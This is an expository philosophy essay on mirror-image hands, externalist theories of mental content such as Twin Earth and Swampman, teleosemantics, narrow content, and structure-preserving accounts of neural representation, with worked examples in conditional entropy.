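Dasgupta explains the dispute with a fictional example adapted from Pooley (2001), *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space*. Suppose matter consists of tiny hand-shaped particles, and that when they collide, the left-handed ones change colour and the right-handed ones don't. A relationist can't use "left-handed" as a basic term in a law. They could pick one particle that has changed colour, call it Changy, and say that a particle changes colour if and only if it is congruent with Changy. But that law would not apply to a possible universe without Changy. Under Pooley's alternative, which doesn't name any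 particle, congruent particles behave alike when they collide and incongruent ones behave differently.

That law fits all the observations, but it has two unusual features. In a universe that contained only two congruent particles about to collide, the law would imply that either both change colour or neither does, but it wouldn't determine which. The law is also non-local, because what happens in one collision depends on what happens in others that may be thousands of miles away. Pooley counts the non-locality against relationism.

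Huggett had reached a less relationist conclusion in *Reflections on parity nonconservation* (2000). He rejected Kant's geometrical argument but held that laws of this kind require spacetime to have an orientation. If he was right, a lone hand could be left or right by matching or failing to match that orientation, though its handedness would still be a relation to something outside it. Hoefer replied that believers in absolute space gain no real advantage from the decays either, since they again have to give each part of space its own basic identity.

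Dasgupta defends Pooley's law by appealing to what the physicists in the story observed. They saw that the particles that changed colour were all congruent with one another, but not that those particles matched an orientation of space. Everything would have looked the same to them if it had been reversed. They also watched collisions one after another, never an entire universe, and once they had seen one particle change colour, Pooley's law was enough to predict the rest.

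Saunders makes a related point with what he calls the Cinderella experiment. A machine contains a left shoe and rings a bell when someone inserts a foot that fits. If we reflect the machine, the shoe and the foot together, the bell still rings. Likewise, if we reflect both a pion decay and the human hand we use to describe it, they still match. For Saunders, a universe and its complete mirror image are therefore one universe described in two ways, and the weak force breaks the symmetry between handed things within that universe. His answer to the worry about non-locality is that the fields that produce the weak force exist throughout spacetime, so each decay has something nearby to match.

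### From one known hand to the rest

The listener needs only one bit of information to work out the handedness of every glove, screw and molecule they have. Once they know which way one decay goes, they can compare each object with the decay or with something they have already sorted.

Similarly, someone who had never seen Britain could draw an accurate map from a chart of the distances between its towns, but the map might come out reversed, with Norwich in the west when north is at the top. Learning that Norwich is east of Birmingham would be enough to put every town in its proper place, whereas adding more towns to the chart wouldn't correct the mistake.

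Huggett applies this reasoning to a person's knowledge of their own hands. Imagine someone whose body and brain are perfectly mirror-symmetric. A light shines on his left hand and he thinks, correctly, "That's my left." Then the light shines on his right hand. Because he is symmetric, the second situation is an exact reflection of the first. If the laws that govern his brain are deterministic and mirror-symmetric, as Huggett thinks the relevant ones probably are, his brain will go through the mirror image of the first process. If what he thinks depends only on how the parts of his brain are arranged relative to one another, he will have the same thought again, this time falsely, so he can't tell left from right.

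To tell which hand a light is shining on, a person would need some asymmetry in the brain. Huggett's deliberately crude example is a woman with an L-shaped part on the left side of her brain and an R-shaped part on the right. Because of this asymmetry, the situation with the light on her left hand is not a reflection of the one with the light on her right, so she can respond to them differently. But a complete mirror-image twin would have the same distances among the parts of her brain, and when the light shone on the twin's right hand, the twin would think, "That's my left."

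## Why do many philosophers hold that content depends on the environment?

A woman and her mirror-image twin may disagree about which hand is the left one, but anyone who saw them side by side could tell the two women apart. Externalists, who hold that content depends partly on a system's environment or history, usually argue from twins that nobody could tell apart:

1. Two people could be exactly alike in all their intrinsic properties.
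2. Those two people could still have thoughts with different contents.
3. If duplicates can differ in a property, the property isn't intrinsic.

It follows that content isn't intrinsic. The third step is just the duplicate test, and the first requires only that duplicates are possible. Nearly all the disagreement is about the second, which philosophers have supported with imaginary cases. Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, calls externalism the received view in semantics and credits this mostly to examples by Putnam and Tyler Burge.

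One pair of twins is enough for the argument, but it would show only that some content depends on the environment, not that all of it does.

### Water on two planets

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. English speakers there use the word "water" for a liquid that falls as rain, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. But that liquid is a different compound from H₂O, with a formula so long that Putnam shortened it to XYZ.

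In about 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and his exact duplicate lives on Twin Earth. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ, although scientists would not discover the difference for about another fifty years. His slogan was that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

Putnam argues that even in 1750 the word "water" did not cover both liquids, because of how people explain such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means, roughly, that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on what they are made of, which people may not know. If a traveller had brought some XYZ to London in 1750, Londoners might have called it water, but they would have been wrong.

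On this account, even facts that nobody knows can affect what a word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that if some of the "water" on Earth had turned out to be XYZ, our word would have referred to both liquids. So what Oscar meant by "water" in 1750 depended partly on the chemistry of lakes he had never seen.

The example has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so a twin on a planet without any water couldn't be an exact duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one, molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is on Earth, people there make pots and pans from it, and the names of the two metals are switched. An Oscar who knows nothing about metals could have a duplicate there whose word "aluminium" refers to molybdenum.

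Burge's *Other Bodies* extended Putnam's argument from words to thoughts. Oscar's twin has never seen, drunk or heard of H₂O. It is hard to see how he could have beliefs about it, so when he and Oscar both think "water is wet", they believe different things.

Anyone with a left and a right hand can see that they differ, which makes Kant's two hands unlike the two Oscars. If someone switched the Oscars overnight (ignoring the water in their bodies), each would fit perfectly into the other's life, and neither would notice.

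The hands also involve much less uncertainty, because once we know whether one is left or right, we can sort all the others. Oscar's internal states, by contrast, are compatible with his thinking about any number of clear liquids. Even if we learned that his "water" is H₂O, we would still not know whether his "aluminium" is aluminium.

### Arthritis in the thigh

In Putnam's story, the twins' physical surroundings differ. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that how other people use words can matter just as much to content.

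He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. He tells his doctor, who explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but accepts this, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

Burge then supposes that the same man had lived in a different community. His physical history is the same, down to every ache he has felt and every word he has heard. But doctors and dictionaries there also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind the man thinks he has in his thigh.

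Burge concludes that in the second community the man has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis there, and he has no other word for it. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which could be true, even though nothing inside him is different. Burge adds that the man could have died as soon as he spoke to the doctor, so the argument doesn't depend on the doctor correcting him.

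The philosopher Gabriel Segal objects that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in a thigh doesn't have the concept of arthritis. He has his own concept, which covers more ailments, and he mistakenly attaches the English word to it. In that case he has the same concept in both communities. The man's reaction to his doctor counts against this. He gives up his belief, but if he had been thinking of his own broader category, he could have replied that they were using the word differently. Segal's view would also apply widely, because most people only partly understand many of the words they use. Putnam, for example, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech.

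It is less clear how far Burge's result extends. McKinsey argues that the arthritis case doesn't show that the meanings of all general terms depend on surroundings, and that what it does show isn't a serious problem for individualism. Burge's conclusion also differs from Putnam's slogan. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that meanings are in the head, but that what makes them the meanings they are is partly outside it. Similarly, a footprint is in the mud, but it is a footprint only because a foot made it.

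### A man made by lightning

Donald Davidson told a third story in a 1986 lecture, which he published the following year. Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes it at length. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles.

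Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise the friends, because he had never met them, and couldn't mean "house" by the sound "house", because he had never learned the word. Davidson also said he didn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

Swampman is like the stump assembled this morning with twelve rings. He has the same surroundings Davidson would have had and differs only in his past. If Davidson was right, the "environment" on which content depends must include the thinker's history.

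It is easy to accept that Swampman can't remember the house, since nobody can remember a place they have never come across, but much harder to accept that he has no thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls philosophers who believe he would have thoughts "Swampman intuitionists". Of the three cases, this one is therefore the least convincing support for the second step of the argument, and philosophers now often use it against theories that make content depend on history.

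### Horses, and cows at night

These stories suggest that content depends on something outside the thinker, but Oscar has countless relations to things outside him. He is some distance from the Moon, for instance, and that doesn't make his thoughts be about the Moon. Externalists need to explain which relations determine content.

One suggestion is that a state represents whatever causes it. Another is that a state represents whatever it correlates with. *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'* (Robins and De Brigard, 2024) describes this second view as more popular among neuroscientists. Fred Dretske worked out a careful version of it in 1981, in which a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C given R is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold.

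Dretske gives the example of a doorbell. If it rings only when a person presses it, the ringing indicates that someone is at the door. But if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, the ringing would no longer indicate that a person is there. Two doorbells with identical insides could indicate different things because only one is in a neighbourhood with squirrels, so indication is relational.

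The trouble is that thoughts can be mistaken. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a horse, but also when they see a cow on a dark night. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and that the cow causes a mistake. Now suppose the state occurs a hundred times, 95 times because of a horse and 5 times because of a cow at night:

- probability of a horse, given the state: 95 ÷ 100 = 0.95
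- probability of a horse or a cow at night, given the state: 100 ÷ 100 = 1

Only the second probability meets Dretske's condition. The state therefore seems to mean "horse or cow at night", and it was accurate all hundred times. Anything else that triggers the state will also become part of its meaning. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for a statement with "or" in it.

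Lowering the required probability doesn't help. With a threshold of 0.9, "horse" qualifies, but so do "horse or cow at night" and "horse or eagle", because adding alternatives can never make a condition less probable. Counting only sightings in good light doesn't help much either. We would need a reason to exclude dark nights, and if the reason is that the state misrepresents things in the dark, we have already assumed that it means "horse".

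The problem also arises when no one has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a case in which Mick's talk about his dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat. If Scott's thought represents whatever causes it, it is partly about talk of dogs.

Fodor's own solution was that one cause depends on the other. Cows at night set off the state only because horses do, but horses would still set it off if cows didn't. So the state means "horse". Robins and De Brigard report several objections. One is that nobody has ever seen a unicorn, so it is unclear why the connection between unicorns and the thought of a unicorn should be the basic one. They consider the most serious objection to be that Fodor's idea of dependence relies on a notion of what *ought* to cause the state, which a theory of content is supposed to explain.

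### What the frog is looking for

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Biologists say pumping is their function, and on one widely held account this is because pumping helped our ancestors survive and the noise didn't. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with it.

Teleological theories of content explain mistakes in the same way. On Dretske's 1986 version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Suppose the horse state acquired its role during a person's childhood because it indicated horses. When a cow sets it off years later, the state fails to perform its function, like the diseased heart, so the person has made a mistake. Content then depends on the past, so two identical brain states could represent different things if natural selection or learning had favoured them for different reasons.

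It isn't always clear what something's function is, though, and Dretske himself found an awkward example. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up to their deaths. The bacteria's history fits two descriptions of the magnets' function. If it is to indicate low-oxygen mud, the magnets have misled the bacteria, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly.

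Philosophers disagree in the same way about what a frog's visual signal means when it snaps at something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the frog that uses the signal. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the part that produces the signal. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect nutrients, so evolution can't have favoured them for doing so. She concludes that the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing".

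If a frog snaps at a small dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it, the frog has made a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Neander's theory still allows for mistakes, such as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand, which isn't small.

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show what he thinks is wrong with Millikan's approach. A mutation allows some kimu to see red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in these kimu means something like "no snorf here" rather than "red". Yet they may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts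 the result. She argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since an animal can think of something as food even though it can't see that the thing is nutritious. On Neander's theory, by contrast, the state means "red".

Millikan and Neander could agree on how a frog's brain works and how it evolved but disagree about what its states represent. So someone who knew everything about a frog and its ancestors would still need a theory of which parts of that history determine that content.

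Robins and De Brigard add that it is hard to get from colours and edges to complex concepts. Unicorns are a problem for the theories for much the same reason as they are for Fodor's: they never existed, so they couldn't have helped anyone's ancestors. One possible reply is that people build such concepts out of simpler ones, but philosophers don't agree on which concepts are simple.

### Swampman again

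The most discussed objection to teleological theories is that they imply a creature with no history of selection would represent nothing. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. His heart pumps but doesn't have the function of pumping. On a standard teleological theory, he can look at a horse and say "horse" without representing a horse, although a neuroscientist who examined him would find nothing missing.

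Millikan, Neander and David Papineau have replied that Swampman is fictional and that their theories are only about real organisms. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that this reply fails and offers another argument in the same spirit. The reply has some merit, because these philosophers want to discover what representation is, as chemists discovered what water is, rather than define the everyday word "thought", and something can pass for water without being water. But they can't ignore Swampman when the question is whether content is intrinsic, because the duplicate test covers possible duplicates, such as Oscar's fictional twin, as well as actual ones.

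Richmond points out in *What Really Lives in the Swamp* that some philosophers use forward-looking functions, which don't depend on a history of selection, and that the Swampman objection isn't aimed at their views.

Someone who is sure that Swampman has thoughts can still be an externalist. His word "water" may refer to H₂O because that is what he will drink and point to from now on. If so, a Swampman on Twin Earth would think about XYZ. The case counts against making content depend on history, but not against making it depend on surroundings.

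The dispute about history also matters for artificial networks, because training is a kind of history. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned using human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. They call such meaning "intrinsic" in the sense that it doesn't depend on human interpreters, not in the sense that every duplicate would share it. If history is essential, a set of weights that matched a trained model's by coincidence would represent nothing, even if it produced the same outputs.

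### What the twins have in common

Some internalists reject the externalists' examples. Segal points out that people have had concepts of ghosts and of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Nothing in the environment can supply the content of these concepts, yet people reason with them and act on them. He suggests that "water" works the same way. An externalist can reply that a concept's content may depend on the environment when the concept refers to something, even if it doesn't when the concept refers to nothing.

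A more common response is to accept that Oscar and his twin think about different liquids, but to add that their thoughts also share a second kind of content. Philosophers call content that depends on the environment wide content, and content that all duplicates share narrow content.

Fodor argued for narrow content in 1987 by considering what causes behaviour. Oscar reaches for a glass because he is thirsty and thinks there is water in it, and his twin makes the same movement. Lakes can affect how Oscar's arm moves only through his senses, nerves and brain. So if the content of a thought helps to explain what people do, Fodor reasoned, it must be something the twins share.

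We have to compare Oscar and his twin in the same place, where their movements would get the same results. Oscar's movements get him H₂O and his twin's don't, but that difference comes from where they are. Similarly, an astronaut on the Moon isn't stronger than someone on Earth just because he can lift a hundred kilograms and the other person can't.

Burge replied that scientists often classify causes by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste might be similar enough for a surgeon to swap them, but they would still be different organs. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that Fodor's reasoning either fails to rule out wide content or rules out all relational properties, including some that scientists use to classify things. Fodor later accepted that some relational properties, such as being a planet, affect what a thing can do. By 1995 he no longer thought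 narrow content was important for psychology.

A better reason for believing in narrow content may come from Saul Kripke's story about Pierre. Pierre grows up in France believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English from the people around him and decides that "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. The wide contents of his two beliefs contradict each other, but Pierre isn't irrational, since he couldn't discover the contradiction just by thinking. We seem to need another kind of content to describe how things look to him. Robert Stalnaker agrees, but doubts that this content must be narrow. He thinks that how the world is according to a thinker may also depend on the thinker's surroundings.

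### A table for "water"

If Oscar and his twin share a narrow content, it might be a description, such as "the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes around here". But words like "liquid" and "lake" may have wide contents too, and replacing them with longer descriptions only brings in more such words.

Stephen White and Fodor proposed instead that narrow content is a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that gives one output for each input:

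wide content = *f*(environment)

Oscar and his twin have the same *f*, but the inputs are different.

| Where the thinker learned "water" | Liquid in the lakes there | What "water" refers to | "Lake Superior is full of water" is true if the lake contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | H₂O | H₂O | H₂O |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |

The word "I" follows a similar rule. Everyone uses it to refer to whoever is speaking, so people who follow the same rule refer to different people.

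The input has to include where the thinker learned the word, not just where they are now. If a spaceship took Oscar to Twin Earth, he would keep thinking about H₂O for a while and mistake the local liquid for it. Burge suggested that after long enough there, Oscar's thoughts would come to be about XYZ without his noticing any change.

### Is narrow content too thin?

Fodor acknowledged that narrow content seems impossible to put into words, because any English sentence we might use to express it would contain words like "water", which have wide contents. This objection seems answerable, since we can describe the rule for "I" without finding another word that means the same, and the table above describes the rule for "water" in the same way. But the table has only two rows. A full one would need a row for every possible environment, and calling narrow content a function doesn't provide a method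 for filling in those rows.

A second worry is that a function can't be true or false, as a belief must be. If Lake Superior contains XYZ, Oscar's twin is right to think it is full of water and Oscar is wrong, though their thoughts have the same narrow content.

An idea that Stalnaker developed for another purpose suggests a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with an example in which Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks "That beaker contains water". In this example, Earth and Twin Earth are two ways our own planet could have turned out, rather than two planets. Each row of the table is a possible situation for Oscar, and the columns show whether the thought he would have in that situation would be true if the beaker contained one liquid or another.

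| Oscar's situation | Beaker contains XYZ | Beaker contains H₂O | Beaker contains sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| He learned "water" from XYZ, and the beaker contains XYZ | **true** | false | false |
| He learned it from H₂O, and the beaker contains H₂O | false | **true** | false |
| He learned it from H₂O, and the beaker contains acid | false | true | **false** |

Each row is a wide content. Oscar doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which row is his. But the bold diagonal entries show whether he would be right in each situation. Together they amount to the claim that the beaker contains the same liquid he learned the word from. That claim is true or false, and Oscar and his twin can both make it.

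Deciding which situations to include in the table is difficult. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker suppose that Oscar's belief that water is wet is something like a sentence in his brain. In a different creature, the same inner sentence might mean that dogs have fur. If we include every creature with that inner sentence, the table will have rows about dogs. If we include only those for whom it means that water is wet, we exclude Twin Earth. We could include only creatures whose sentence has the same narrow content as Oscar's, but then we would need to know that content before making the table.

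David Chalmers avoids this by not requiring the thought to occur in the situations. He uses scenarios, which are complete descriptions of how the world might be, as far as anyone could tell without evidence. The narrow content of a thought is the set of scenarios in which we should accept the thought as true if we took the scenario to be actual. If we learned that the liquid in our lakes had been XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. The narrow content of "the lakes contain water" therefore includes a Twin Earth scenario as well as an Earth one. The thought "someone is thinking" is false in a scenario without thinkers, as it should be, whereas the diagonal method gives no answer because nobody there has the thought.

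Narrow content of this kind seems substantial enough to count as content, but it is more doubtful that psychologists need it. It describes something that Oscar and his twin have in common when they reach for their glasses. But Stich argues in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* that Fodor's version sorts mental states too coarsely and too erratically for a serious scientific psychology. An earlier suggestion for naming narrow contents has a similar fault, because it puts everyone who believes that water is wet into one group, along with all their duplicates. A chemist and a small child would then share a narrow content, though they would draw very different conclusions from their beliefs.

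### Which row is Oscar in?

Suppose Fodor or Chalmers is right about narrow content, and a neuroscientist knows everything about Oscar's brain but nothing about where it came from. At best, she could write out the whole table for "water", but she couldn't tell which row applied to Oscar, because his twin's brain would have given her the same table. If Earth and Twin Earth were equally likely, she would have one bit of uncertainty about which liquid he was thinking of.

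In practice she would probably know that the brain came from Earth and correctly conclude that Oscar was thinking about H₂O. But she would be relying on background knowledge about Earth, as the forester relies on knowledge about trees. If she didn't know where the brain came from, examining it more closely wouldn't help, and she would need evidence from outside it, such as a sample of water from Oscar's well.

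## How far can internal structure narrow down what is represented?

A neuroscientist who studied Oscar's "water" state on its own could infer little about what it represents. But that state is connected to his states for rain, ice, thirst and lakes, and through them to many others. Structuralists hold that a state represents what it does because of its place in a pattern of relations that matches a pattern in the world. If they are right, someone who knew the whole pattern could rule out most of what Oscar might be thinking about, much as someone with a list of the distances between the parts of a hand could work out which part is the thumb.

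### A map inside the head

Structuralists usually start with the example of an atlas. Two dots 6.5 centimetres apart can represent Swansea and Cardiff as 65 kilometres apart, though neither dot looks like a city. The dots and the cities share an arrangement, so if one dot is closer to a second dot than to a third, the same is true of the cities. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie call this second-order resemblance. It suits brains because nothing in a brain has to be red or round to represent a tomato. The states for red, orange and blue only have to be related to one another as the colours are.

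Paul Churchland developed a version of this idea for neural networks. If each unit's activation is a coordinate, a pattern of activity across three units is a point in a three-dimensional space. Churchland used faces as an example, and thought they would need at least twenty dimensions. A review of his book *Plato's Camera* describes how learning gradually alters the connections between neurons until each population of neurons maps some domain. On his view, a point on such a map gets its content from the map as a whole.

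This raises the problem with which Churchland (2009), in *Neurosemantics*, begins: how to match one person's concepts with another's so that the meanings are the same. Two people have different numbers of neurons, so we can't compare their brains neuron by neuron. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing the distances between states instead. Here is an invented example with two small networks:

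| Input | Activations in a network with two hidden units | Activations in a network with three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (3, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Car | (0, 6) | (2, −4, 4) |

In both networks, the cat state is 3 from the dog state and 6 from the car state, and the dog and car states are √45, or about 6.7, apart. The two networks therefore have the same internal geometry. Laakso and Cottrell trained real networks on the same categorisation task. The networks' hidden units, which lie between input and output, reached similar arrangements even when the networks differed in how many hidden units they had or how their inputs were encoded.

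Churchland thought this answered his critics. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that he had confused a neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with a space of meanings, whose dimensions are features such as the width of a nose. Shared geometry explains how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but not why those states should have the same content.

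The example supports them. All three distances are different, so someone could match the rows of one network with those of the other even if the first column were missing. But they couldn't tell that either network had anything to do with animals. The words "cat", "dog" and "car" come from a researcher who knew what the inputs were.

Fodor and Lepore also ask how much of the map two people must share for their concepts to be similar. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your map has a dimension that mine lacks, and the geometry alone doesn't determine whether our concepts of Nebraska are similar. Churchland was content with similar meanings rather than identical ones, but Fodor and Lepore think similarity is too weak. Being comatose on one's deathbed is a lot like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true if Nixon is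 comatose.

There is still reason to expect a capable system's internal structure to match the world in some way. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, because there are far too many possible inputs to memorise. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels, so there are far more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe. But internal states that reflect the structure of the world are still compatible with several interpretations of what they represent.

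### One interpretation for every symmetry

A structure-preserving map pairs internal states with things in the world so that the relations carry over. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a definition along these lines. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. A map *f* from the vehicles to those things preserves structure if, for any vehicles *a* and *b*,

V(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if H(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

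For the atlas, V could be "is within 5 centimetres of" and H could be "is within 50 kilometres of". Shea allows *f* to take two vehicles to the same thing, since a brain might have two states for one place. If *f* takes each vehicle to a different thing and leaves out nothing in the domain, the match is exact, and mathematicians call it an isomorphism.

When an internal structure matches a domain exactly, it has as many exact matches with that domain as it has symmetries. The proof is short:

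1. Take one map that works and call it *f*.
2. Relabel the internal states by any symmetry and then apply *f*. A symmetry leaves every relation unchanged, so the combined map works too. Different symmetries give different maps.
3. Now take any map *g* that works. Follow *g* from the internal states out to the world, and then follow *f* backwards from the world to the internal states. This relabels the internal states and keeps all their relations, so it is a symmetry. Every map that works therefore comes from a symmetry by the method in step 2.

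The four points in the discussion of Kant's hands had only the trivial symmetry, so if four villages were those distances apart, someone could use the distances to put the right name on each. The four corners chosen from a box have four symmetries, so if the villages were spaced like those corners, four ways of naming them would fit the distances.

### Eight headings on a ring

Suppose an animal has eight internal states, one for each heading (north, north-east, east and so on). The examiner doesn't know which state stands for which heading but can tell that the states form a ring, with each one next to two others. She numbers them 0 to 7 in order around the ring.

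If she ignored the ring, she could assign the eight headings to the eight states in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 ways. The ring rules out all but 8 × 2 = 16 of these. She can choose any heading for state 0, state 1 must then be the next heading clockwise or anticlockwise, and those two choices determine the rest. The 16 interpretations are the eight rotations of the ring, each with its mirror image.

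We can measure this ambiguity with H(I|R), the conditional entropy used earlier for the tree rings. For a particular representation *r*, the uncertainty about the interpretation is

H(I|R = *r*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each interpretation given *r*, and the sum includes every interpretation. H(I|R) is the average of this over all the representations the examiner might encounter. When there are *n* equally likely interpretations, the formula gives log₂ *n*, so 16 interpretations amount to 4 bits.

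| What the examiner knows | Interpretations left | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| There are eight states for eight headings | 40,320 | 15.3 bits |
| The states form a ring in the order of the headings | 16 | 4 bits |
| The ring, and that state 0 is north | 2 | 1 bit |
| The ring, that state 0 is north, and that state 4 is south | 2 | 1 bit |
| The ring, that state 0 is north, and that state 2 is east | 1 | 0 bits |

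Once she knows that state 0 is north, she only needs to find out whether the numbers run clockwise or anticlockwise. Learning that state 4 is south doesn't help, because it is opposite state 0 and would be south either way. Learning the direction of any other state would tell her. This last bit of information is like the one that distinguishes a left hand from a right hand, or a map of Britain from its mirror image.

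The interpretations may not be equally likely. If she knew that state 0 was north and had reason to be 90 per cent sure that the numbers ran clockwise, the ambiguity would be 0.47 bits rather than 1.

One way to find out which state represents north is to turn the animal north and see which state becomes active, but that uses information from outside the brain. An irregularity could also identify the state. Suppose the animal faces north much more often than any other direction, and one state is active much more often than the others. If the map has to pair the most common state with the most common heading, only two interpretations are left. But the examiner then has to know about the animal's habits as well as its brain. In general, an irregularity among the states helps her only if she knows of a matching irregularity in the world.

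Small irregularities may not help in practice to identify what is represented. If eight feeding spots were spaced almost evenly around a pond, and a brain reproduced their spacing perfectly, there might be only one exact way to match the brain's structure to the spots. But an examiner whose measurements were a few degrees out couldn't distinguish that match from the 15 others produced by rotating or reflecting it.

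The ring also suggests a reply to a dilemma that Fodor and Lepore pose for Churchland. As they read him, he thinks causal links to the world give the dimensions of a map their meaning. They ask why a link to dogs can't give the concept of a dog its content without a map, if a link to red things is enough to give the redness dimension its content. A structuralist could answer that structure reduces the number of links a brain needs. In the ring, two well-chosen states need causal links to their headings, and the places of the other six in the ring then determine which headings they represent. The example doesn't show whether brains work this way.

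### Twenty-five numbers and a picture

In *Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations*, Lässig converts a five-by-five-pixel picture of a square into a list of 25 numbers. The list looks like a square only when someone arranges it in rows, and nothing in the numbers requires that arrangement. To resolve this, Lässig adds relations that link the entries for neighbouring pixels.

There are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways to assign 25 entries to the 25 positions in a square grid, or 84 bits of ambiguity if all are equally likely. If each entry has links to the ones directly above, below and beside it, only eight assignments fit, differing by rotation or reflection, which leaves 3 bits of ambiguity.

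Whether those 3 bits matter depends on the picture. If it shows a square exactly in the middle, all eight arrangements look the same, so the examiner knows what the picture shows even though she can't tell the top left corner from the bottom right. If it shows a letter F, she gets eight different pictures and can't tell which one is correct.

If there are only two units and a measure of how similar they are, swapping the units leaves the similarity unchanged, so two interpretations remain. Accordingly, Lässig found that his matching procedure did no better than chance on pairs of output neurons.

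Lässig acknowledges that nobody can compute H(I|R) without further assumptions, because the range of possible interpretations is unmanageable and it isn't clear how a representation is related to them. He suggests that preserving relations might be the link. The count of 16 for the ring assumed that relations are preserved, that "is next to" is the relation to preserve, and that the states represent headings. The main objections to structuralism are objections to these assumptions.

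### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can learn from science only the structure of the physical world, not what the things in it are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that, if so, we can learn almost nothing from science except how many things there are. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, then any collection with enough members has relations that give it whatever structure we like.

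For example, you could label each of eight teaspoons with a different compass heading and call two spoons "adjacent" if their headings are next to each other. The spoons would then form a ring, wherever they are. "Adjacent" is a peculiar relation, but it is a definite set of pairs.

The same argument applies to the headings. Eight things can be arranged in a ring in 2,520 different ways, most of which put north next to a heading that isn't beside it on a compass, such as south-east. If all these arrangements count, the examiner has 16 interpretations for each, or 2,520 × 16 = 40,320 in total. She is back at 15.3 bits, so knowing about the ring has not narrowed the possibilities.

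The obvious reply is that not every set of pairs should count as a relation, but it is hard to justify excluding the arbitrary ones. For the internal side of the match, Lässig proposes physical requirements. The elements should be objects with objectively identifiable boundaries, and a relation between two elements should physically connect them. If the elements are carbon atoms, a bond between two atoms can be a relation between them, but a bond in some other molecule can't. What counts as an element or a relation must also stay the same over time, so that a bond isn't treated as a relation at one moment and as an element the next.

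Even among respectable physical relations, there may be several to choose from. Poldrack points out that there is no single correct space in which to compare patterns of brain activity for similarity. For example, three patterns across two neurons might be (1, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1). The first pattern is much closer to the third than to the second in distance, but closer to the second in angle, because those two point in the same direction. A researcher who uses the same measure on two brains can compare them fairly, but that doesn't show that either brain uses that measure.

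Shea therefore requires that the system itself use the match. His main example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for nearby spots tend to activate one another, even though the cells aren't laid out in the brain the way the spots are laid out on the floor. When a rat is resting, these cells can fire in a sequence that corresponds to a route it is about to take. If the rat chooses a route by picking the shortest sequence that leads to food, as Shea supposes, it uses activation between cells as a stand-in for closeness between places. On his account, that is why the activation represents closeness.

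Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we could define a relation among the calls that matches the predators' heights. A monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other two, so the calls don't represent height.

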